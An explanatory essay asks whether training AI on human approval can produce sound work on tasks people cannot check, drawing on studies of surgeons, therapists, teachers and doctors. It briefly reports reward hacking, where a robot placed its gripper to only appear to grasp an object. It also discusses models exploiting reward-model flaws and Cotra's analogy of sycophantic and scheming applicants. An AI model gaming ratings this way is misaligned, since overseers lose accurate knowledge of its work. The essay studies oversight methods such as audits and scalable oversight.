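# AI training on tasks beyond human checking, and the comparison with human professionals

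## The comparison with human professionals and the argument against it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can compute this score, called the training signal, for some tasks. For much of the rest, developers have relied on people to say which of two answers they prefer.

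People cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, and developers would like AI to do a good deal of such work, including research whose errors reviewers would often miss. One defence of training on human opinion is that doctors, engineers and lawyers mostly do sound work, even though their clients mostly cannot judge it either. The argument against this defence concerns how these professionals became good at their work.

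### Ratings and checks

Training on human opinion is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration, carried out with DeepMind, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The system used those choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores any behaviour. It practised against that estimate and showed the person the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. The robot needed about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

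The version for language models is similar. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people compare two responses to the same prompt, a second language model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model then trains against the reward model's scores. The usual rule for fitting the reward model, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also uses, is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

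$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects r only through the raters' choices and only as far as raters can recognise it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that gives a reward only when the response is verifiably correct. The program might check the final answer to a maths problem against the known one, or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, partly because a learned reward model is an approximation and the model being trained can learn to exploit its flaws. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness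 mostly can't be made verifiable.

Three terms in this comparison apply to both people and machines. *Approval* is a favourable rating that a judge gives to work without knowing for certain whether it is right. A homeowner who gives an electrician five stars because the sockets sit straight is expressing approval. *Verification*, or a check, is a procedure whose result depends on whether the work is right and not on how it looks to the judge, such as a meter reading that shows whether the earth connection works. A *verified training stage* is a period in which checks score a learner's attempts at the relevant kind of task, before approval replaces them. For example, an apprentice might wire practice boards for two years, with an instructor testing each one with a meter, before any homeowner leaves a review.

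Human ratings and approval overlap heavily without being the same thing. A rater who knows the right answer, or works it out, is performing a check. Watching a backflip comes close to that, since a clip that looks like a backflip generally is one. The same OpenAI project also produced a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters there were giving approval, whatever they thought they were doing. (The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues for depth.)

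### Why the comparison is attractive

No published source seems to make the comparison with human professionals in exactly this form, so the version here is reconstructed from parts that can be attributed to specific authors.

Economists have studied the client's problem for decades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe "credence goods", goods and services where the expert knows more about what the customer needs than the customer does. For example, a car owner whose mechanic replaces the engine can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. Someone who commissions a bridge or a heart operation is, if anything, less able to judge what was needed.

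So clients go by impressions. In *What factors do patients consider when choosing a hand surgeon?*, a survey at clinics in New York, most patients had found their surgeon through a referral from a doctor, relatives or friends. In *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Barriers to Accessing Gynecologic Oncologists*, which concerns surgery for ovarian cancer, patients trusted their doctors because of their role, bedside manner and how well they explained things, and did not ask about the surgeon's experience. Even a doctor's referral may not be a proper check, since the referring doctors in *Factors Associated With Primary Care Physician Decision-making* judged surgeons largely from anecdotal interactions.

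*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) searched for online ratings of the 614 cardiac surgeons listed in the five US states that publish surgeons' death rates. The correlation between a surgeon's rating and the risk-adjusted share of bypass patients who died within 30 days was −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ratings averaged 4.4 out of 5 overall, and the average was the same for the quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and the quarter with the highest. The lack of correlation may be partly noise, since the median surgeon had only four reviews. Although patients' ratings carried almost no information about who operated well, the average death rate was only 1.68%.

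A defender of training on approval can point out that people can evidently do good work even when the approval they receive does not closely track its quality. If a rater can judge an AI system's legal advice about as well as a patient can judge a surgeon, the defender can argue that there is no reason to expect the advice to be worse than the surgery.

"Mostly real" needs some qualification. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments in which researchers sent undercover customers to experts. In one, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs by car mechanics were unnecessary. Such failures can leave the client content, because a needless repair looks much like a needed one. Still, 130 of the dentists gave the right answer, and the comparison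 only requires that most professional work be sound, though surgeons are a better basis for it than mechanics.

The economist Robin Hanson gives the closest attributable version of this argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* He was answering Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had warned that machine learning would favour goals that are easy to measure over the ones people care about. Hanson drew on the economics of agency, which studies people who pay others to act for them. Economists in that field have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, hiring people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child does worse as the candidates become more capable. On this view, anyone who thinks AI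 is a special case has to argue for it.

### The child who inherits a company

Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, imagines nearly the same child but reaches a much gloomier conclusion. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company and manage everything else, using only an interview or work trial the child designs, without résumés or reference checks. The applicants include "Saints", who want to help; "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and "Schemers", who want the money and power for their own purposes.

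Cotra considers three tests the child might try. The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy and choose the most sensible one, but an eight-year-old cannot tell a sound strategy from one that merely sounds good. The child could pick the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own, but the company would then be run as an eight-year-old would run it. Or the child could give several adults temporary control and keep the one under whom things seemed to go best, but this favours anyone who can make things seem to go well. Karnofsky's retelling in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* stresses that the child cannot tell whether a trial went well or only appeared to. In the analogy, the child stands for the human trainer, and hiring stands for the training process, which searches through many possible models and settles on one that performs well, judged by its outward behaviour.

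The surgeon's patient and Cotra's child are both poor judges, but the patient chooses among people whom medical schools, senior surgeons and licensing boards have already screened, having seen the results of real operations. Cotra rules out résumés and references, which removes every trace of such screening and gives the story a good part of its force. Hanson's twelve-year-old faces no such rule, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Hanson also lists conditions that make agency harder, including agents' hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes. Both are plausible features of work that nobody can check.

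Hiring selects among adults who already have their abilities, whereas training produces abilities, a difference that neither child example captures. High ratings may bring a surgeon more patients, but they do not teach the surgeon to stitch an artery. In RLHF, the model learns from the ratings themselves. This is a difference of degree, because a language model already has many abilities from predicting text. Cotra's applicants are all capable adults, so the main doubt concerns their motives, but a developer who trains on approval also has to worry about competence.

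### The argument in four premises

The argument against the professional comparison can now be set out in full:

1. Professionals do real work under client approval largely because they formed their skill where something checked the results.
2. Some of the tasks that people want from advanced AI have no such verified training stage.
3. On those tasks, approval must supply the training signal.
4. Approval is least reliable on those tasks, and training exploits its errors.

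Conclusion: the case of the professionals gives no reason to expect that training on approval will produce real work on those tasks.

Premises 2 to 4 closely resemble an argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on plans to hand alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) over to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Human approval of such work does not indicate that it is correct, and training towards approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues add that human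 researchers also make systematic errors on these tasks, but they expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. Premise 1 and the use of the other three against the comparison with human professionals come from the reconstruction, not the paper.

The argument removes one reason for trusting AI trained on approval, but it does not by itself prove that the training will fail. Suppose someone expects a new footbridge to hold because the one next to it does, and then learns that engineers load-tested the old bridge but nobody has tested the new one. They have lost that reason for confidence, but the new bridge may still hold. Predicting that the training will fail would require separate evidence, most of it bearing on premise 4.

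### Where the replies attack

One reply to premise 2 is that even if nobody can check every output on a hard task, checking some of them may provide enough of a verified stage. Karnofsky mentions one form of this partial verification, the randomised audit, in which trainers pick some questions, try unusually hard to find the right answers, and penalise the model heavily for any wrong answer they would otherwise have believed.

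One reply to premise 3 is that models may generalise, applying what they learned on some tasks to tasks they never trained on. If they do this well enough, developers can train them on tasks that can be checked and need not use approval as the training signal for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the suggestion that training on a widening range of largely checkable tasks will lead to such generalisation. Cotra reports a related hope among optimists, that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them will also answer honestly where people are confused or mistaken.

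Scalable oversight targets premise 4. *Scalable Oversight*, a reference page last edited in April 2026, describes it as the problem of supervising AI outputs reliably even as AIs become smarter than humans. Most proposals give the human judge help from AI, for instance by having two systems debate each other or by breaking a large judgement into smaller ones. If that works, approval on hard tasks could be more reliable. Bowkis and colleagues regard generalisation and scalable oversight as the leading candidates for training AI on such tasks, but think both have serious unsolved problems.

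All of these replies are consistent with the claim that approval alone is not enough, since they offer developers something to add to it. A successful attack on premise 1 would do more for the professional comparison, because it would mean that checked training was never the main thing keeping professionals reliable. Economists offer several other explanations for that reliability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to the Hippocratic Oath, its counterpart in law, and warranties. In a large laboratory market that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, liability (a rule that sellers must provide service good enough to meet the customer's need) greatly improved results, while making sellers charge only for the service they had provided did little. In a follow-up experiment, less than a quarter of the sellers behaved as the standard assumption of self-interest predicts. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude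 that customers should not choose experts by their training alone and should worry more about experts' attitudes towards customers, which counts against premise 1.

This evidence is less awkward than it looks, because the experimenters tell the sellers what the customer needs. The results therefore bear on whether experts use their knowledge honestly, and hardly at all on how they acquire it. The threat of a lawsuit may make a surgeon careful, but it does not give a novice the skill to operate. Liability also depends on someone establishing afterwards that the work was bad, which is a form of checking.

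Good motives also would not carry over to AI automatically. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes much of human decency to an inbuilt drive it calls "Approval Reward", but still predicts that future AIs will be ruthless. If something like that drive explains why surgeons can be trusted, a defender of the comparison needs evidence beyond the surgeons' record that training an AI system on approval would give it the same drive.

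## Verified training and what it gives human professionals

Premise 1 is that professionals do sound work largely because checks shaped their skill. Psychologists have spent decades studying a closely related question, when to trust an experienced person's judgement, and much of what they found supports the premise. But some professionals have had access to their own results for years without improving, so access to checks can't be the whole explanation.

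### Two conditions for skilled judgement

The best-known answer comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other people whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored information that supplies the answer. A commander who senses that a house is about to collapse has noticed a pattern that went with collapse in earlier fires, perhaps without being able to say what it was.

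Recognition can produce skill only when two conditions hold. First, the environment has to contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. There are very likely early signs that a building is about to collapse, but probably no public signs that a share is about to rise, because the price would already have risen in response. Second, people need an adequate chance to learn the cues, which for Kahneman and Klein means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

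Verification gives professionals feedback that does not depend on how convincing their judgments sound. For example, when a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit suspects that a baby has an infection, a blood test can check the suspicion. Some experienced nurses could detect infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not tell researchers how.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he was convinced that he could predict how the candidate would do. He remained convinced even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless.

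The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expert performance in 1992, and Kahneman and Klein report how the occupations divided:

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
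| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The usual comparison is with doctors, engineers and lawyers. Of these, only doctors are covered here, and their record is mixed. Court judges are also covered, and they did badly.

Test pilots and admissions officers fit premise 1 well. A test pilot finds out almost at once that a manoeuvre was a mistake, whereas an admissions officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Stockbrokers fit less well. They get prompt, unambiguous feedback from share prices every day, but they learn little from it because there are hardly any valid cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein give the same explanation for the poor record of the political experts Philip Tetlock studied, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. So a poor record can come from a lack of feedback or from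 an unpredictable world, and only a lack of feedback bears on the premise.

The mixed row matters more for the comparison with AI. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be expert on "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well without knowing whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals tend to get ample feedback on short-term judgements but delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, so they can gain confidence from the first and carry it over to the second. Neither they nor observers can easily tell where their skill ends. The claim that "doctors do real work" is therefore too broad to rely on, since it may be true only of the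 parts of medicine where results come back quickly.

Feedback can also be prompt, clear and misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments that teach the wrong lesson "wicked", and took an example from the writer Lewis Thomas. An early 20th-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions came true, which seemed to him excellent evidence. But the patients fell ill whether or not his intuitions were right, so their illness did not test those intuitions.

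### Therapists who could see their results

Psychotherapy is a harder case for premise 1. Therapists get plenty of practice but few clear signs of whether a conversation helped, so on Kahneman and Klein's account they should learn little from experience. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* at the counselling centre of a large US university. They followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of 4.7 years of data per therapist and nearly 18 years for the longest-serving.

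Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships, and work or study. Goldberg and colleagues subtracted each patient's last score from the first and divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores in the whole sample. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, which is about what therapists achieve in clinical trials. This figure fell by 0.012 with each additional year of a therapist's experience. The decline was tiny, equivalent to one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients, but it remained when the researchers controlled for how ill the patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, and the therapist's age and caseload. Patient outcomes trended upward for 67 of the 170 therapists.

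In Germany, Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (*Does practice really make perfect?*, 2022) repeated Goldberg and colleagues' analysis and found largely no association between experience and outcome. So "no improvement" is a safer summary than "decline".

As therapists gained experience, the odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% a year. A patient not coming back is among the clearest signals a therapist gets, but it is closer to disapproval than to a check on whether the treatment works, since people can leave a therapist who would have helped them and stay with one who won't. The therapists seem to have become slightly better at keeping patients, but not at treating them.

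So far this fits premise 1, but the therapists could see the questionnaire scores in real time and use them however they liked, so they did have the results that are supposed to teach professionals. Part of the explanation may be that the score measures how the patient is doing but doesn't show which remark in which session made the difference. A patient can also feel better for reasons outside therapy, such as exams being over. Compared with the nurses' blood test, the score is a weak guide to what the therapist should have done differently.

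Another part of the explanation may be that nobody made the therapists act on the scores. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* covered 153 therapists and 5,128 patients over seven years at a Canadian mental health agency. This agency also tracked outcomes, but it organised much of its work around them. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, which three of the researchers wrote, supervisors routinely reviewed patients' scores with therapists. Staff also met regularly with an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not progressing, and picked out specific skills to practise, such as strengthening the working relationship with a patient. The therapists improved over time by a small but statistically significant amount, and hiring better therapists or losing weak ones did not appear to explain it.

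These results come from one agency with no comparison group, and the agency changed several things at once, so they can't show which changes mattered. Taken alone, the evidence for deliberate practice (effortful work on particular weaknesses) is weak. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that time spent on improving therapeutic skills predicted better outcomes, but that part of the study included only 17 therapists. When Janse and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in 2022, the total time therapists reported spending on learning activities did not predict outcomes.

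Still, the contrast between the two workplaces suggests that a check helps only if it changes what the learner does next. AI training has an advantage here because a reinforcement learning algorithm automatically adjusts the model in response to scores, while a therapist can see a bad score and carry on as before.

The therapists also pose a problem for premise 1 in another way. They were helping people from the start, so their usefulness did not depend on learning from their own results at the centre. Some of it presumably came from earlier training and from treatments that researchers had tested in trials. Some of the apparent benefit may not have come from the therapists at all, since the study had no untreated group and included only patients whose first score was in the clinical range, and people who start at a low point often recover somewhat anyway. But some of the benefit probably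 came from ordinary human abilities, such as listening well, that no stage of professional training verified.

### Students who preferred the wrong professors

University teachers' clients are their students, who rate them every term, and the US Air Force Academy gave economists a nearly ideal experiment on what those ratings track. In most universities, good students may seek out good teachers, which makes it hard to tell what the teacher contributed. The Academy's registrar assigns students to sections of required courses at random, apart from spreading groups such as women and athletes evenly. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

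They concentrated on introductory calculus, where professors had almost no way to inflate their own students' results. Students in every section followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. The professors divided the marking by question, so the same professor marked a given question for every student in the course. Afterwards, even students who chose a humanities degree had to take courses that build on calculus, including Calculus II and several in engineering, again with professors they could not choose.

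This gave Carrell and West three measures of each calculus professor: students' evaluations, their marks in calculus, and their marks in later courses. Students of professors with higher evaluations tended to do better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) and worse in later courses (−0.31). The pattern held for all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including one on how much students had learned. The professor who ranked last for students' later results ranked sixth on evaluations.

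The students gave good evaluations to professors who really did raise their marks in the current course, so they were not responding to charm alone. But they apparently couldn't see whether the teaching would help them a year later. Patients can be in a similar position. *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, a study of 56 Ethiopian anaesthetists, reported average patient satisfaction of 85%, although three in five patients had at least one critical incident.

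A more uncomfortable result for premise 1 concerns the calculus exam, which was a check. Its marks depended on whether the answers were right, and students' opinions of the professor did not enter into them. Yet professors who raised marks on that exam did not, on average, raise marks later. Let λ₁ be a professor's effect on marks in the introductory course and λ₂ the same professor's effect on marks in the follow-on courses. Carrell and West estimate the share of the first effect that persists into the second as

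$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_1)} = \frac{-0.0004}{0.0028} \approx -0.14$$

If everything a professor added to calculus marks had lasted, ρ would be 1. The estimate is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that any of it lasted. Carrell and West also report a rank correlation of −0.68 between the two effects, but the underlying covariance is so uncertain that it's safer to conclude the effects are unrelated than strongly opposed. The stakes for any one student were modest, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation in either setting.

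Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every professor had a copy of the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it. Or students disappointed by their calculus marks may have worked harder afterwards. Whatever the cause, a check is useful only to the extent that it tracks what people ultimately want. Training calculus teachers to raise exam marks would have been verified training, but it would not have detectably improved their students' later work.

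There is also some evidence here that professionals can become good at something even when it earns them less approval. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better in later courses than students of less experienced teachers. If experience was the cause, these professors learned to teach for the long run even though student evaluations gave them an incentive to do the opposite. But the comparison is between different people. The Academy's lecturers are typically younger officers with master's degrees, who may differ from senior professors in many ways besides experience. Some professors also taught the follow-on courses, where they could have seen what new students had failed to grasp.

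### What surgeons can see in other surgeons

Approval from fellow experts has a better record than approval from clients, at least on some tasks. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each to provide one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video for technical skill from 1 to 5, without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with an externally audited register of 10,343 patients.

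Average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%. By contrast, Okike and colleagues found almost no relationship between patients' online ratings of heart surgeons and the surgeons' death rates. The two studies cover different operations and can't be compared directly, but the difference is about what one would expect if the raters in the Birkmeyer study had learned from their own operations which movements lead to bleeding and leaks. Birkmeyer and colleagues did not test how the raters learned to judge skill, so this remains an inference.

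Later work found limits to what ratings of a surgeon's skill can predict. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the editor, warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of surgery, since the technique for a gastric bypass is fairly standard. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) found that the bypass ratings did not predict how the same surgeons' patients fared after a related operation, the sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter.

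Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, collected videos of sleeve operations from 25 surgeons, so raters saw the same operation whose outcomes were measured. The ratings still did not track the overall complication rate, but they did track some specific failures. Patients of the top-rated surgeons needed another operation in 0.24% of cases, against 0.92% for the bottom-rated, and had less bleeding and fewer obstructions. Skill could make less difference because the sleeve is technically easier and severe complications were rare with every surgeon.

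The ratings also did not predict longer-term results. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) looked at 3,631 bypass patients a year after surgery. Patients of the best-rated and worst-rated surgeons had lost almost the same share of their excess weight (67.2% and 68.5%). Diabetes had gone away more often among patients of the worst-rated surgeons.

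These results may mean that surgeons can judge what they get quick feedback on. Bleeding shows up within days, while a patient's weight a year later depends on many things, and the surgeon may never hear about it. But the same results would appear if a surgeon's dexterity had little effect on weight loss after a year, which is the explanation Scally and colleagues lean towards. In that case, the raters didn't miss anything in the videos that would have predicted weight loss. These studies can't separate the two explanations, and with 20 surgeons, each quartile contains only five.

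### Seniors who approve of juniors

Much of professional training relies on the approval of seniors. A senior doctor watches a junior one and fills in an assessment form. A partner in a law firm reads an associate's draft and decides whether they like it. If professionals learn mainly from their seniors' opinions, a defender of training AI on approval can say that professional training is much like RLHF with better-informed raters.

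Whether this works depends on where the seniors' opinions come from. Researchers identified the cues that experienced neonatal nurses were using, some of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a course for newcomers. A new nurse who takes the course learns from other people's judgement, but blood tests had already shown that judgement to be right. The typhoid physician, by contrast, could have taught a generation of students to feel tongues and approved of the ones who did it best. People can pass on knowledge through many rounds of teaching and approval, provided that results corrected somebody's judgement along the way.

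Researchers in Klein's branch of psychology face the same issue when they decide whom to study, because they usually identify experts by asking colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this method only where there is evidence that the colleagues' consensus reflects something objective about performance. When firefighters say that a fire would not have spread as far under another captain, their opinion is based on having seen many fires spread.

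Seniors' approval can fail to predict results even in a field where results are plentiful. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained US hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays of their patients. At the end of training, each doctor had a set of "milestone" ratings from the training programme and a score on the national certification exam. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the gap in deaths is roughly three per thousand admissions. High milestone ratings, even for medical knowledge, which the exam also tests, were not associated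 with fewer deaths or readmissions.

The supervisors' ratings carried some information. *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents* (Hussaini and Milligan, 2016) summarises research in which supervisors' ratings of medical knowledge correlated with exam scores, and Gray and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a reduction in deaths of up to about 5% among patients of highly rated doctors. But although the supervisors had spent years in hospitals seeing patients recover or die, a written test was still a better predictor of outcomes for a junior doctor's future patients than the supervisors' overall opinion of that doctor. The surgeons who rated videos judged only a single procedure, without knowing who was performing it, and their scores were averaged with those of at least nine others. It seems plausible that experts' approval is most reliable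 when they judge a specific piece of work of a kind whose results they know, and less reliable when they give an overall opinion of a colleague they are used to, but nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam, so the findings warrant some caution. Other evidence supports them, but much of it also comes from exam bodies. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania and found that a score one standard deviation higher on the US licensing exams was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. They did the research within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the exam data. An older review, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, describes mixed results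 for whether a doctor is certified, which is a cruder measure than exam scores. In one study of heart attacks, certified doctors met more of the standards for good care, but their patients were no more likely to survive.

More importantly, these studies show that a check can identify good doctors, but they don't show that checks made those doctors good. Someone who does well on an exam may have been a stronger student from the beginning. A newer test tells doctors immediately after each question whether they were right. ABIM (2025) reports that patients of doctors in the top-scoring quarter had an 8% lower seven-day death rate than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The feedback cannot have caused this difference, because the patients were treated in the two years before the doctors started taking the test. Direct evidence that checked training produces skill in doctors would require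 an experiment that withheld such training from some of them, and hospitals probably wouldn't agree to that.

### Conscience, lawsuits and colleagues

A rival explanation is that professionals are reliable because of what they want and what they fear. Most surgeons presumably care whether their patients live, and they can lose a lawsuit, their licence or their colleagues' respect. If this explanation is right, a surgeon who had received little reliable feedback would still take care, read the journals and ask for help, and verified training would explain only a small part of professionals' reliability.

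Some of the evidence favours this, including the experiments on liability. Kahneman and Klein also observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will send a client to someone who knows the material better. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because being wrong put them personally at risk. Since professional skill is patchy, the habit of refusing such questions may do a great deal to make professions look reliable from outside, because the client of a careful engineer mostly sees work the engineer is good at.

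Motive is a weaker explanation of the skill itself. The therapists at the university counselling centre did not improve, although they were accountable for their work and probably few were indifferent to their patients. State law required licensed therapists to complete 24 hours of approved further education every two years. Trainees had one to three hours of supervision a week, and their supervisors watched recordings of their sessions. The typhoid physician's diligence, if anything, did harm, since a less diligent physician would have touched fewer tongues.

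Motive can also improve work by leading professionals to check their results. A surgeon who cares is more likely to ring the ward the next morning to find out how the patient is, and more likely to change something if the news is bad. Miller, who worked on the therapist studies, writes that most therapists devote little time to deliberate practice because it is hard and progress is slow, and that a supportive community keeps people at it. On that view, the Canadian agency's success came from checks and motivation together. The two are also hard to separate in the statistics. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate exams, which check doctors' knowledge, to a higher likelihood of sanctions over fitness to practise.

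If motive and accountability turned out to be the main cause, the argument against the professional comparison would lose its first premise and much of its practical advice. A well-motivated professional would do sound work whether or not the task could be checked, so checkability would no longer be a good guide to whether training for a task is likely to go wrong. Developers would have less reason to worry about missing verified stages and more reason to ask what their systems are motivated to do and who or what could hold them to account. This would help the defence of training on approval less than it might seem to, because the surgeons' record would still not show that ratings can instil such motives.

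The best evidence against motive as the main cause is that expertise is uneven. Shanteau found good performance among grain inspectors and accountants and poor performance among psychiatrists and court judges, yet there is no obvious reason why the first group should be more conscientious or more afraid of their colleagues. Similarly, an auditor has the same conscience and fear of being sued when checking accounts receivable as when searching for fraud, but is often much better at the first. The two tasks differ in whether there are reliable cues and whether the auditor ever finds out about a mistake.

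## Tasks that no one can check during training

Premise 2 is that some of the tasks people want from advanced AI have no verified training stage. For this to be true, some of those tasks must be impossible to check by any method in time for training. It is not enough for the work to be beyond human ability, meaning nobody could produce it unaided, or beyond human checking, meaning nobody could confirm it by reading it. A developer can still train on such work if a program can check it (*machine-checkable* work) or if events soon show whether it was right (*outcome-checkable* work).

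### Superhuman work with a verified stage

The board game Go is the simplest example of work that is beyond human ability but still easy to check. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. At the end of each game, the rules of Go determined the winner, and the result was scored as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

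For each position, the program's neural network produced a probability for every possible move (p) and a prediction of the winner (v). A search then looked ahead from the position and arrived at better move probabilities (π). Training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's moves towards the ones the search gave more weight, and the third keeps the parameters small. The formula includes no human judgement of moves. The search relies on the network's predictions, and training fits those predictions to the results of the games.

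In about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, which gave it roughly 19 results a second to learn from. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. Professionals who rated moves by how sound they looked would presumably have marked down some of the moves that made AlphaGo Zero stronger.

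The alignment researcher Jan Leike made a similar point in a talk when he said that people can see who won a chess game without understanding the strategy (Leike, 2023, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). Mathematical proofs have no such visible result, and mathematicians have traditionally checked them by reading. But a proof can also be written so that a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean.

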